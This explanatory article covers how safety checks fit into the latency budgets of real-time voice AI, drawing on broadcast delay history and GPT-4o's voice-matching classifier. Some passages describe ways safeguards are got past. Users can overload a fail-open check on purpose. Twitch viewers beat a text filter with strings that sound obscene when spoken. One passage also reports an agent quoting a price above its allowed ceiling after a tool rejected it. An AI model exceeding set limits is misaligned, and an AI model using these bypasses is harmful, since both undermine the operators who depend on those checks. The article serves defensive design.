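# Latency budgets and safety checking in real-time voice AI

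## How a spoken reply spends its time, and where a check can fit

Real-time voice AI is software that holds a spoken conversation with a person at roughly the pace of human speech, such as a telephone agent or the voice mode of a chat assistant. Operators often add safety checks, which are separate programs, usually small classifier models, that judge whether a user's request or the system's reply breaks a rule, such as a ban on instructions for making a weapon. If it does, the check can stop the reply. These checks are easier to fit into a text chat, where the reader will wait a few seconds and the service can delete a message it should not have shown. On a phone call, the listener notices a one-second pause, and the service cannot take back a sentence once the listener has heard it.

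Engineers therefore work with a latency budget, the total time a system may take before its reply begins, and divide it among the steps that must happen first. They usually measure this time as time to first audio, which runs from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the reply. A safety check that must finish before that sound uses part of the same budget.

### How fast people answer each other

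The budget is small because human conversation is quick. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared ten languages, some from traditional indigenous communities and others spoken worldwide. Ten researchers filmed everyday talk on five continents and each drew 350 question-response pairs from the recordings, according to Scientific American's *Universal Social Rules Underlie Languages*, which a team member co-wrote. The gap between the end of a yes/no question and the start of the response averaged 208 milliseconds (ms) across the ten languages. The averages ranged from 7 ms for Japanese speakers to 469 ms for Danish speakers, according to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Open questions probably take longer because they are harder to answer, but even the slowest of these averages is under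 half a second.

Gaps this short are puzzling because a speaker needs more than 600 ms to prepare even a single word. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, conclude that people predict how the other person's turn will end and compose their reply while that person is still talking. Waiting for silence would be too slow. A consonant such as "t" can last up to 180 ms, so a listener needs about 200 ms of quiet to tell the end of a turn from the middle of a word, and at least another 200 ms to react. Most voice systems do wait for silence, which delays every reply.

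People read meaning into long gaps before a reply. In the recordings that Levinson and Torreira review, a gap above 300 ms makes an unqualified "yes" less likely, and gaps of 700 ms or more are associated with refusals and hedged answers. One telephone caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answers his own question, "Probably not." *Neural Sensitivity to Conversational Inter‐Speaker Gaps in the Broad Autism Phenotype* (Neo, Witkowiak and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on 63 students with simulated phone calls in which one friend asks another for a favour. The answer was always the same recording of "sure", played after either 200 or 700 ms. Listeners rated it 3.69 out of 6 after the short gap and 3.25 after the long one, a modest drop. *Whose turn is it anyway?*, an analysis of video calls, found that speakers also treat a silence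 caused by the network as a missing answer, and repeat themselves or prompt the other person. With a voice agent, that second attempt can overlap with a reply that is already on its way.

People seem to give machines more time to reply than they give each other. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had participants talk to virtual reality characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. The experience degraded above 4 seconds. Spoken fillers such as "Hmm, let's see..." made the wait feel shorter, but a processing icon with a sound did not significantly help. The study did not test delays shorter than 1.5 seconds, so it cannot show whether half a second would have been better still. Its results may also not carry over to telephone agents, which cannot use gestures to fill a pause as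 a virtual character can. Between the 200 ms people take to answer each other and the 4 seconds above which the experience degraded, extra checking makes the conversation somewhat more awkward, and a designer has to decide how much awkwardness to accept.

### Three designs of voice system

In a cascaded pipeline, a speech recognition model turns the user's audio into text, a language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesis model reads it aloud. Most deployed systems work this way, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026). Before the pipeline can speak, it must decide that the user has finished (turn detection), finalize the transcript, generate the first words of the answer and synthesize the first fragment of sound. Older systems used a fixed timer for turn detection, ending the turn after about 300 ms of silence, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang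 and colleagues, 2026). Newer ones add a trained model that also weighs intonation or wording. The cascade is attractive for safety checking because both the request and the reply exist as text along the way, and an ordinary text classifier can read them.

A turn-based speech-to-speech model replaces the chain with one model that takes in audio and produces audio. It needs no transcript or separate synthesizer, but it still has to wait for turn detection and then generate its first piece of sound. The time saved can be small. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) gives about 702 ms to first audio for a speech-to-speech service and about 755 ms for a cascade. Campbell's (2026) guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, *Understand and improve voice agent latency*, likewise calls a well-tuned pipeline "highly competitive". The operator also gives up the intermediate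 text. Any transcript comes from a side process and may arrive after the reply has begun.

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, without fixed turns. In the open research model Moshi, the user's audio and the model's own run as two parallel streams, and the model generates the choice to speak or stay silent as part of its output, as *Instruct-FD* (2026) explains. Such a model doesn't have to finish anything before it speaks, so it can murmur "mm-hm" in the middle of the user's sentence or start answering before the sentence is over. OpenAI's GPT-Live is also full-duplex in this sense. Researchers also apply the term to cascades that merely keep the microphone open during playback, while *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (2025) uses "pseudo-full-duplex" for systems that only alternate between listening and speaking. The difference matters for safety checks because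 a model without turns has no obvious moment when the request is complete and the reply has not yet begun.

OpenAI's GPT-4o set expectations for voice response times in May 2024. OpenAI reported an average of 320 ms and a minimum of 232 ms, compared with 2.8 to 5.4 seconds for the cascades ChatGPT had used until then. Those figures are now old, and they were never a guarantee of the delay a phone user would experience. In March 2026, *TASTE2* (2026) timed ChatGPT Voice through its mobile app and found an average of 1,370 ms to first audio, including network time.

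### A budget, step by step

Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) is detailed enough for a worked example. Twilio sells telephone connections to software developers, and the guide's figures are launch targets for a straightforward cascade. The guide gives a total of 1,115 ms from the user's mouth to the user's ear, of which 885 ms is spent inside the agent platform. The times for the last two steps in the table follow from those totals by subtraction.

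| Step | Time (ms) | Running total (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Network in: travel, buffering, decoding | 95 | 95 |
| Turn detection, with recognition running alongside | 350 | 445 |
| First token (word or part of a word) from the language model | 375 | 820 |
| First synthesized sound | 100 | 920 |
| Handoffs between the services | 60 | 980 |
| Encoding, buffering, return trip and playback | 135 | 1,115 |

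Turn detection and recognition share a row because they overlap, and turn detection usually takes longer. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, timed both in two cascades. The final transcript was ready about 235 ms after the caller stopped speaking, and in at least 99% of responses it arrived before the turn detector decided. Shortening the detector's wait risks interrupting people who pause mid-sentence. Braun (2026), in *Voice-Light*, ran several detectors on 1,673 silences from real conversations. The two best policies each cut off only one of the 37 speakers who had merely paused, and they took about 655 ms on average to decide. Compared with that average, the row's 350 ms for both steps looks optimistic.

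A blocking check is a safety check that must finish before the reply is played. If it takes 200 ms, the total rises 18%, from 1,115 to 1,315 ms. Twilio sets an upper limit of 1,400 ms for the whole trip and 1,100 ms for the platform. With the check, the platform's share would be 1,085 ms, only 15 ms under its limit. Checking both the request and the reply, at 200 ms each, would exceed both limits.

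Running the check alongside other steps can reduce this delay. A check that reads only the user's words can start at the same time as the language model. The model and the synthesizer need 375 + 100 = 475 ms before there is anything to play, so the check delays the reply only by the time it takes beyond 475 ms. A 200 ms check adds no delay, and a 600 ms check adds 125 ms. A check on the reply cannot start until the model has written some of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the check waits for a first sentence of 15 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second. The sentence then takes about 300 ms and the check another 200 ms. The caller waits about 400 ms longer than with no check if synthesis runs during the check, and about 500 ms longer if synthesis starts afterward.

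Other published budgets are at least as tight. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a medical phone agent that allows 150–300 ms for turn detection and recognition, 500 ms for the first token and 100–200 ms for synthesis. These steps total 750–1,000 ms against a goal of about one second, so a 200 ms check fits only when they take close to their minimum times. Braun reports a median of 758 ms for a working cascade, but that measurement runs from when the system detects the end of speech to when the server releases its first audio, so it omits part of the user's wait.

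The waits are longer when measured at the listener's end. Popoca Moran and colleagues played 47 recorded lines of a Spanish-speaking truck operator to agents that negotiate freight prices, and timed the silence from outside the software. Two cascades, built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit at their default settings, took medians of 2,616 and 3,090 ms to give a substantive answer. The frameworks' logs understated the wait by 9% and 22%, mainly because they left out the audio's travel time. GPT-Live, for which OpenAI publishes a figure of 0.8 seconds, took 2,445 ms.

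The same experiment also measured something close to a blocking check. Before naming a price, the agent had to submit it to a small function that returned "accepted" or "rejected", and the cascades usually stayed silent until the result came back. Responses that used this or another tool took 1.0 to 1.1 seconds longer than those that did not. The comparison is rough because the model chose when to call a tool, but the added delay is about five times the 200 ms in the example above. A check that the language model has to call is slow because the model must write the call and wait for the result before it starts its answer. A classifier that the surrounding software runs directly avoids this round trip.

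### Why the slow replies matter most

Half of all replies are slower than the median, so engineers also quote the 95th percentile, the time within which 19 out of 20 replies arrive. For the two cascades that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured, it was 4,554 and 4,630 ms, past the point at which Maslych and colleagues saw the experience degrade. Much of the spread in the LiveKit agent's response times came from its turn detector, which in 31% of responses mistook a finished turn for an unfinished one and waited 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6. The language model's response time also varies. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* reports that the first token took 278 to 784 ms over cloud services, and 4.3 seconds when a self-hosted model had to start cold.

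A caller can meet slow replies even when the median reply is fast. If one reply in twenty is slow and the slow ones fall at random, a 20-turn conversation has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of containing at least one. In practice slow replies cluster, for example after long questions. *TASTE2* found that ChatGPT Voice took 1,056 ms to answer a 4-second question and 2,240 ms to answer a 60-second one. Budgets built from typical values also assume that different steps are rarely slow at the same time. Twilio's upper limits for recognition, first token and first sound add up to 1,500 ms, but its upper limit for the platform that contains all three is 1,100 ms.

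A safety check sometimes runs slowly, and its value depends on what the system does then. An operator cannot leave a caller in silence indefinitely, so the software needs a cut-off and a rule for what to do if the check has not finished by then. A system that fails open plays the audio anyway, while one that fails closed withholds it. Suppose a check usually takes 200 ms but exceeds a 500 ms cut-off one time in twenty. If the system fails open, one reply in twenty goes out unchecked, and by the arithmetic above 64% of 20-turn conversations include at least one. If it fails closed, the same share of conversations have at least one reply withheld, nearly always a harmless one. Users can also exploit a system that fails open, because if long or tangled requests slow the check, they can send such requests deliberately to get unchecked answers.

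Fillers make failing closed more tolerable. A stock phrase such as "one moment" needs no check, because its wording is fixed in advance, and the findings of Maslych and colleagues suggest that it makes a long wait feel shorter. It gives the check another second or two, after which the system has to say something else.

### Four places for a check

The earliest place for a check is on the user's words, before the model answers. A check there can stop a dangerous request before any of the answer exists, and it can run while the model is starting up. However, Campbell notes that LiveKit's software by default lets the language model start on a partial transcript, so a draft answer may exist before the user has finished the sentence. This does no harm as long as nothing plays. A more serious limit is that the check covers only the request, and an innocent question can get a bad answer. In a cascade,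 the check also relies on the recognizer's transcript, which can be wrong. The recognizer in the freight experiment got 5 to 6% of words wrong overall but about 13% of the spoken amounts, and when the caller corrected "eighteen thousand" to "eighteen thousand five hundred" it usually lost the "five hundred". A word that decides a safety judgment could be lost in the same way.

A parallel check runs while the system is already generating or playing the reply. It can also be a blocking check if it holds back the sound, as the check on the user's words did in the worked example while running beside the language model. When playback does not wait, the check adds nothing to time to first audio, but the listener can hear unsafe speech before the check stops it, which is called exposed speech. The freight negotiations show this risk on a small scale. GPT-Live can talk while it waits for a tool,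 and it began speaking before the result came in 79 of the 121 responses that depended on a price or compensation result. In one call, it offered 24,000 pesos, above the 21,000 ceiling, after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. How much a parallel check can still prevent depends on the lead, which is how many seconds the generated reply is ahead of what the listener has heard. With a lead of three seconds, a verdict that takes one second arrives in time.

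The third place for a check is between generation and playback. Braun's Voice-Light has a gate there. It starts preparing a reply after as little as 160 ms of probable silence, but holds the text and audio until it has confirmed that the user's turn is over and the words in the transcript have not changed. Those are checks on turn-taking, but a safety check could use the same gate. It would judge the actual reply before anyone heard it, which neither a check on the request nor a parallel check that doesn't hold back playback can do. The delay falls mainly on the first sentence, because a sentence of a dozen words takes four or five seconds to say, and the system can generate and check the next one in that time. However, because the check judges the reply piece by piece, it may release the opening of an answer whose harm becomes clear only in the fourth sentence.

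The last place for a check is after the conversation, when a reviewer or a slower, stronger model can go through the whole exchange without a latency budget. This after-the-fact enforcement cannot take back what was said, but it can lead to a warning or a closed account, and it can draw on patterns that no single sentence reveals. It depends on an accurate record of what the user heard, which a voice system does not produce automatically. In one Pipecat call that Popoca Moran and colleagues examined, the caller's "ok" cut the agent off at the start of an offer. The log kept the agent's full message, including a closing question about whether the two sides agreed, and placed the "ok" directly after it, so the caller appeared to have accepted terms he never heard. Voice-Light guards against this by adding to its history only the audio that the user's browser confirms it has played.

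## The broadcast delay in live radio and television

Radio stations began delaying live broadcasts decades before voice AI existed. The delay of several seconds gives someone in the studio time to remove a forbidden word before transmission, and most listeners never notice it.

### From tape to memory chips

Stations began using a broadcast delay with call-in shows because they could not predict what a caller would say. Nobody is sure who built the first one. One claim is that it was at a station in Allentown, Pennsylvania, in 1952. In an account of early talk radio, Mishkind describes a seven-second system that the engineer Russell Tinklepaugh built for the New York host John Nebel, whose talk show began in 1954.

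Ed Harvey, who hosted the first call-in programme at WCAU in Philadelphia around 1960, explains in Radio World's *Talk Radio* how such a machine worked. Engineers added a second head to a tape recorder, so that one head recorded the conversation and the other played it back when the tape reached it. At 7.5 inches per second this took 3.5 seconds, which implies about 26 inches of tape between the heads. In that time Harvey had to take in what the caller had said, decide whether it was acceptable and, if it wasn't, press a "Panic Button" that cut off both the tape and the telephone. Listeners then heard a few seconds of silence. After what Harvey calls an unfortunate incident on a programme with a football coach, the engineers halved the tape speed, which doubled the delay to seven seconds.

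Stations used delays because they risked losing their licences. US law forbids obscene, indecent or profane language on the air, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, can fine them for it. In 1978 the Supreme Court confirmed that the government may restrict broadcast speech more tightly than other speech. EBSCO's *Tape-Delay Broadcasting* links this ruling to the use of delays.

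By then the audio company Eventide was replacing the tape with computer memory. The company's own history, *Flashback #9.2*, dates the decision to 1977, when memory chips had become just cheap enough to use. One circuit board stored 800 ms of sound, which the company says would have required "a fast trigger finger". Eight boards stored 6.4 seconds, enough for a string of swear words or a short slander. Eventide's founder, Factor, described the design to audio engineers in November 1978 in *A 6.4-Second Digital Delay Line, Uniquely Designed for Broadcast Obscenity Policing*, and applied for a patent the following April.

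### Discarding the last six seconds

Factor's patent *Broadcast delay line* (1981) describes a unit that samples the studio sound, stores it in memory and plays it out about six seconds later. An operator listens to the studio live and presses a "dump" button on hearing an obscenity or a libel. This cuts the delay to zero, so the broadcast skips to the live sound and the six seconds still in memory never air, including any harmless speech around the offending word. If the operator presses the button more than six seconds after the word began, some of it has already aired.

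After a dump, the station is live and has no protection, so the unit has to rebuild the delay while people keep talking. Factor's unit jumps back 8 ms at a time, fading out the current sound while fading in the sound from 8 ms earlier. This avoids the drop in pitch that reading the memory out more slowly would cause. Restoring six seconds takes 750 jumps. The unit can make them during natural pauses, where they are inaudible, and the speaker seems to talk a little more slowly. If the jumps slow the speech by a tenth, full protection returns after about a minute. A few announcers hardly paused, and Eventide used broadcasts by one of them, Allison Steele, to calibrate the product.

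A simpler method is to fill the gap with other audio. Stations with tape machines played a bleep or a jingle while the tape delay built up again, and Radio World describes a later low-cost Eventide unit that automatically replaces the deleted material with a recording. Listeners know that something has been cut, but the delay is back as soon as the jingle ends.

### Television after the 2004 Super Bowl

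Delays of several seconds were already customary on live television when CBS broadcast the Super Bowl on February 1, 2004. CBS delayed the sound by five seconds but not the picture, according to the 2008 appeals court opinion reproduced in *CBS v. FCC Wardrobe Malfunction Case* (2015). At the end of the halftime show, Justin Timberlake tore away part of Janet Jackson's costume, and her breast was visible for nine-sixteenths of a second. A five-second delay on the picture would have been long enough to block the image.

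CBS extended the delay to five minutes for the Grammy Awards the following Sunday so that censors could edit pictures as well as words, the Los Angeles Times' *Super Bowl Fallout Still Shaking Things Up* reported. The censors found nothing to remove. A year later, CBS planned a delay of five to ten seconds for the Grammys and was using delays on all its live entertainment, according to Today. In 2006 ABC put an entire Super Bowl, including the game, on a five-second delay, which Next TV's *ABC to Tape-Delay Super Bowl* called a first for the event. Small stations had less choice because of the price of such equipment. CBS's five-minute video system cost more than $250,000, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

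No fine had yet forced these changes. The FCC had, however, tightened its rule in March 2004, in a case about an expletive that the singer Bono used at the Golden Globe Awards in January 2003. Its staff had let the broadcast pass because the word was fleeting. The FCC (2004) overruled them, warned that a single expletive could now bring a penalty, and told broadcasters that they could avoid a penalty by successfully running "a delay/bleeping system". The FCC did not issue the $550,000 fine for the Super Bowl until March 2006. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out in 2008 and again in 2011 because the FCC had punished CBS under a policy it had not announced beforehand.

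### A delay still needs someone to use it

Fox aired the 2003 Billboard Music Awards on a five-second delay. The transcript in the FCC's *Complaints Regarding Various Television Broadcasts* (2006) covers 22 seconds in which the presenter Nicole Richie used three expletives. Her co-presenter had opened the exchange by reminding her that the show was live and telling her to watch her language. Fox blocked the first expletive, but the audience heard the other two moments later. Fox had silenced one word without discarding the whole buffer, so the five seconds were probably still available for the next one. More likely, Fox missed the other two because each word needed its own decision and they came soon after the first.

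A far worse failure came in September 2012, when Fox News was showing a police chase in Arizona from a helicopter and the driver stopped, got out and killed himself on air. According to Next TV's *Fox News Channel's Shep Smith Apologizes for Accidentally Airing Live Suicide*, the anchor, Shepard Smith, said afterwards that the programme had gone on a five-second delay only when the man left the car. Smith had stopped talking for about ten seconds while the delay was set up. Next TV's *Fox News Accidentally Airs Live Suicide* describes him shouting "Get off it!" as the man raised the gun. The producers did not cut away in time, and a Fox executive blamed "severe human error".

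By Fox's account, the producers had five seconds after the shot to cut the picture, and longer counting from when the gun appeared. One person with a finger on a button can react much faster than that. But Smith, who had recognized the danger, needed other people to make the cut, and they had introduced the delay moments before. The journalism institute Poynter (2012) advised stations to practise using their delay systems and to switch to a very wide shot when a scene becomes tense, so that a late cut does less harm. It also noted that Fox could have recorded the chase and shown parts of it afterwards.

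The delay may not have been running at all. In *Rodriguez v. Fox News* (2015), the Arizona Court of Appeals wrote that Fox normally used a short delay but did not do so here. The court was deciding whether a lawsuit by the man's family could go ahead, and at that stage it had to assume that the family's factual allegations were true, so its statement is weak evidence against Fox's account at the time. By either account, Fox did not have a working delay throughout a chase that could plainly end in violence.

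Broadcasters needed a delay of several seconds largely because people are slow to react, and an operator may freeze or wait for an instruction. Software could remove part of this problem, since a classifier can return a result in a few hundred milliseconds. The delay would still have to be long enough for the classifier to receive the speech it needs to make a classification.

### Why seven seconds cost a listener nothing

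On a call-in show, the host and the caller talk without any delay. The buffer delays only what the audience hears, and the audience doesn't answer. Listeners wait once, at the start, and then hear continuous sound. They tolerate other delays just as easily. According to Radio World's *Until the End of Real Time*, the digital system used by US stations adds three or four seconds for encoding and about 4.5 seconds more so that receivers can switch smoothly between digital and analogue sound. Adding a 6.4-second profanity delay puts the audience about 15 seconds behind the studio.

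With a voice agent, the person the check protects is also the one waiting for an answer, so the buffer delays every reply. A 6.4-second buffer would add more than two minutes of silence to a conversation with 20 replies. Each wait would also exceed 4 seconds, the threshold above which Maslych and colleagues found that the experience degraded.

The dump button doesn't transfer well to voice AI either. A radio station can jump to the present because the host has kept talking, which gives the station newer audio to broadcast. When a check rejects an AI system's answer, there may be nothing newer to play. The system then has to generate a replacement or use a stock phrase, much as the older stations played a jingle.

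### What half a second can hold

A voice agent could tolerate only a much shorter buffer, perhaps 200 to 500 ms. A 200 ms buffer would keep the wait within the upper limit of Twilio's latency budget, but a 500 ms buffer would exceed it by about 200 ms. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 2.5 words a second, 200 ms holds half a word and 500 ms holds one word or two short ones, compared with 16 words for Eventide's 6.4 seconds.

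The buffer must also cover the time the check takes to run. If a check needs *w* seconds of speech to recognize a problem and then *c* seconds to process it, a buffer of *B* seconds keeps the whole problem off the air only when *B* is at least *w* + *c*. Otherwise the listener hears roughly *w* + *c* − *B* seconds of it. A check that takes 200 ms to run would use up a 200 ms buffer, leaving no time to collect speech. With a 500 ms buffer, it could analyze 300 ms of speech, which is less than one average word.

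That may be enough to catch a short slur or swear word from a fixed list, but not to judge a sentence. "You should never mix these two cleaners" and "You should mix these two cleaners" are identical until the third word. The check can use what came before, including the user's question, so it can still stop a dangerous answer partway through. But if it needs three seconds of speech, or seven or eight words, to recognize a set of instructions as dangerous, the user will hear the first 2.7 seconds of them with a 500 ms buffer and a 200 ms check. A 6.4-second buffer would let the check block the instructions before the user heard any of them.

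This arithmetic assumes that the system, like a human speaker, produces speech no faster than it plays it. In a cascaded pipeline, the language model writes a sentence much faster than the synthesizer can speak it, so a half-second delay can give a text check the whole sentence. The narrow window matters most when the check has only audio to work with and that audio arrives at speaking pace. This could limit what an operator gains by buffering GPT-Live's audio before playback.

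### An AI host with ten seconds to spare

Live streaming falls between a broadcast and a conversation, because viewers type messages to the host while everyone else listens. *Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) describes an AI host of that name that promotes its maker's product on Twitch with no human operator. Viewers wait about ten seconds for an answer after sending a message, down from about 40 seconds in the first test broadcast. None of this delay is deliberate. The language model runs on a single inexpensive graphics card and needs more than eight seconds to produce its first sentence.

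Ottilie hides the wait by continuing to talk. When an answer is ready, the system discards the queued narration, fades out the current sentence over 150 ms and reads the viewer's message aloud before replying. The audience hears the host turn to a viewer, as a human presenter would. A 200 ms safety check would lengthen the wait by only about 2%.

Viewers began testing the host on the first night. Some sent strings of letters that are meaningless in writing but sound obscene when a speech synthesizer reads them. Others used no banned words but asked the host for sexual talk or to repeat a phrase many times. Twitch's moderation filter, at its strictest setting, held none of the three trap messages Chen replayed through it, because it classifies messages by their written meaning.

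Chen then added two gates. The input gate drops unsafe messages before they reach the model. The output gate checks everything the audience could hear, including viewers' names and the chat messages that the host reads aloud, which a check on the model's answers alone would miss. The gates match long banned terms even when a user has spaced out the letters, and check for suspicious patterns such as a request to say something many times. They match short terms only as complete words, because an earlier version also removed harmless messages containing "join". This rule requires the full text, because a check that had received only half a word could not determine whether the word had ended.

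Chen does not report how many attacks the gates have stopped since. The gates check spelling and the wording of requests, so a new string that is obscene only when spoken aloud could still get through if it is sent without any of the familiar phrasing.

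## GPT-4o in 2024: stopping a model from speaking in the wrong voice

In 2024 OpenAI found that GPT-4o's voice mode sometimes began to imitate the user's voice. No check on the words could have caught this, because the fault was in the sound. OpenAI added a classifier that compares the voice of the reply with the approved voice while the model is still generating the reply. Comparing voices is easier than judging what a reply means, but a reliable comparison still needs about a second of speech or more.

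### Why a speech model can copy a voice

A speech-to-speech model generates sound much as a text model generates words, by repeatedly predicting what comes next from everything in the conversation so far, including the sound of the user's voice. Moshi, for example, produces 12.5 frames of sound a second with eight tokens in each, or 100 tokens a second, according to *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026). These tokens carry the pitch and timbre of a voice as well as the words. People's voices seldom change in mid-sentence, so a model that has learned to continue recordings convincingly has also learned to keep the same voice.

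Developers deliberately use this ability. *PersonaPlex* (2026) describes a model built on Moshi that takes a voice recording as part of its instructions and speaks in that voice. OpenAI likewise put a sample of the approved voice in GPT-4o's system message, the instructions that come before the conversation. Once the user spoke, the model could continue in at least two voices, including the user's.

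OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety report, includes a recording in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like the tester's. More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tried versions of the model from March to June 2024. OpenAI describes unintended voice imitation as rare but gives no count.

In a footnote, OpenAI links some cases to very short and often inaudible messages from users who were in noisy places, such as drivers using the phone hands-free, or who had just coughed. OpenAI adds that turns are more often cut short or malformed in voice conversations than in text chats. It does not explain why this leads to imitation. The model may process a nearly empty turn as unfinished and predict more of the user's speech. If so, mistakes in turn detection can cause safety problems as well as awkward pauses.

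### Preset voices, training and a classifier

OpenAI's first safeguard was to allow only a few preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. This deals with deliberate impersonation, where someone uploads a clip of another person and asks the model to speak in that person's voice.

The second safeguard was training: in every audio example OpenAI used to shape the model's behaviour, the ideal reply was in the voice from the system message. The model learned to follow that sample rather than whichever voice it had heard last. Training makes imitation less likely but can't rule it out, and OpenAI still listed imitation as a weakness of the finished model.

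The third was the classifier, which runs while GPT-4o generates audio. If the voice in the output doesn't match the chosen preset, the classifier blocks the output and the system ends the conversation. This is drastic, but continuing could be worse, because once the model has said a few words in the user's voice, those words are part of the audio it builds on, and the imitation may well persist.

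### How software compares two voices

OpenAI does not describe the inside of its classifier, but the usual method is well known. A neural network turns a clip of speech into a vector, a list of perhaps 200 numbers. Developers train the network so that clips of the same person give vectors pointing in similar directions, whatever the person is saying. To compare two clips with vectors *a* and *b*, the software computes their cosine similarity:

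similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. If it falls below a threshold, the software reports a different speaker. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), a tool for producing synthetic conversations, flags a character's voice when the similarity between consecutive lines drops below 0.9. Gautam's *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (2026) arrives at a threshold of about 0.33 for a different network, so a threshold applies only to the network that produced the vectors.

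Raising the threshold catches more impostors but rejects more genuine speech. Researchers therefore often quote the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally common. It depends heavily on how much speech the network receives. *Recursive Attentive Pooling for Extracting Speaker Embeddings from Multi-Speaker Recordings* (2024) measured it for pairs of single-speaker clips cut to various lengths:

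| Length of each clip | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 16.4% |
| 2 seconds | 5.2% |
| 3 seconds | 2.7% |
| 5 seconds | 1.4% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% |

One second of speech contains only a few vowels and consonants, so the difference between one person's "oh" and "ee" can hide the difference between two people's voices. With more speech, the differences between sounds average out.

An operator checking its own model can do better than the first row, because only one of the two clips has to be short. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard networks on matching one-second test clips to five-second reference clips. The networks had error rates of 3.9% to 4.8%, compared with about 1% on full-length recordings. Training them on short clips as well lowered the rates to 3.3% to 3.7%.

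Telling voices apart is much harder on real calls. Gautam tested whether a voice agent could distinguish its caller from a television or a colleague in the background, using less than a second of telephone speech. The lowest error rate was 28.7% on calls assembled for the test and 30.6% on live traffic. Another network's error rate rose from 29.8% on the assembled calls to 51.3% on live ones, which is no better than guessing. A check on the model's own output avoids most of these difficulties because it receives clean digital sound, before a telephone line degrades it. The second network's poor result on live calls is still a reason for caution about figures that come only from a company's internal tests.

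The voice can also change in the middle of a reply, so the software has to keep checking it. *Active Voice Authentication* (2020) does this with a moving window of about one second. *Target Speaker Identification* (2026) found that two half-second chunks gave excellent results, for a total delay of one second. Just after a switch, a one-second window still contains mostly the old voice, and it takes a second to fill with the new one. If the audio plays as soon as the model produces it, the listener hears two or three words in the wrong voice before the software can confidently detect the change. A half-second buffer would roughly halve that number, and checking the audio more than a second before it plays could reduce it to zero.

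A larger, more general model is not necessarily better at detecting a change of voice. *SpeakerSleuth* (2026) tested whether large models that take in both audio and text could tell if each speaker in a dialogue kept the same voice. The models missed even changes from a man's voice to a woman's when the conversation otherwise made sense. One of the dedicated networks Gautam tested has only 6.4 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and needs little enough computation to run continuously.

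### What 96% precision means when the fault is rare

OpenAI reports its classifier's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall, the share of real deviations it catches. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 across a sample of other widely spoken languages, and recall was 1.0 for both. The tests included speech in the wrong preset voice, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and recordings of various people.

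Precision depends on how common deviations were in the test set, which OpenAI does not disclose. Suppose 100 of 200 samples were deviations. The classifier catches all 100. If 96% of its alarms are correct, it also raises about four false alarms among the 100 normal samples (100/104 is about 0.96), which is a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

In use, deviations are far rarer than that. If one reply in 10,000 deviates, and the classifier catches every deviation but wrongly stops 4% of the other replies, it makes about 400 mistaken cutoffs for each correct one.

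A false-alarm rate of 4% per reply would also make the product unusable, because a conversation with 20 replies would have a 56% chance of ending by mistake (1 − 0.96^20). The true rate must have been lower. OpenAI's figures describe performance "over a conversation", so the 4% may apply to whole conversations, though that would still end one in 25 of them by mistake. Or the test set may have contained fewer deviations. If they made up a tenth of it, the same precision would mean a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. But if only one reply in 10,000 were a real deviation, 46 of every 47 cutoffs would still be mistaken. OpenAI acknowledges that the system disconnects more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English.

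An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several windows to agree. *Active Voice Authentication* took a majority vote over all the windows in an utterance and made no errors on its own recordings. In a live reply, however, the listener may hear each extra window of speech before the check finishes.

OpenAI reports perfect recall without saying how many deviations it tested. If there were 100 and the classifier caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI also limits its claim to "meaningful" deviations without defining the word.

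OpenAI does not report how long the classifier takes to detect a wrong voice, which is the most important omission for a latency budget. The classifier could achieve a recall of 1.0 over a conversation whether it detected the voice after half a second or after ten. OpenAI also does not report how much audio the classifier needs or whether the system holds back sound while the classifier runs, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much speech in the wrong voice a user would hear before the system stops it.

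### Why a voice is easier to check than an answer

Even with a second's delay, checking the voice suits live speech better than checking the meaning. The operator knows the permitted voice before the conversation starts and can compute its vector in advance. Every second of speech contains evidence about who is speaking, whatever the words are. A classifier for meaning may have to wait for a particular word, and it has to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones across countless possibilities.

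Late detection is also less harmful. Two or three words in the user's own voice are unsettling, but a fraudster would need much more than that to fool a relative or a bank. The operator can therefore run the comparison in parallel. OpenAI relied on other safeguards for the content of the reply, including a text classifier run on transcripts.

The comparison becomes less reliable if the permitted voice drifts. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) measured how closely the speech component of an open full-duplex model matched a voice that was not in its training data. Similarity to the sample fell from 0.757 to 0.685 over four turns, while the words stayed just as intelligible. A threshold of 0.7 would have accepted the first turn and rejected the fourth, although the model was not imitating anyone else. The researchers attribute the drift mainly to the use of unfamiliar voices, which supports using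 a small set of preset voices that the model has been well trained on.

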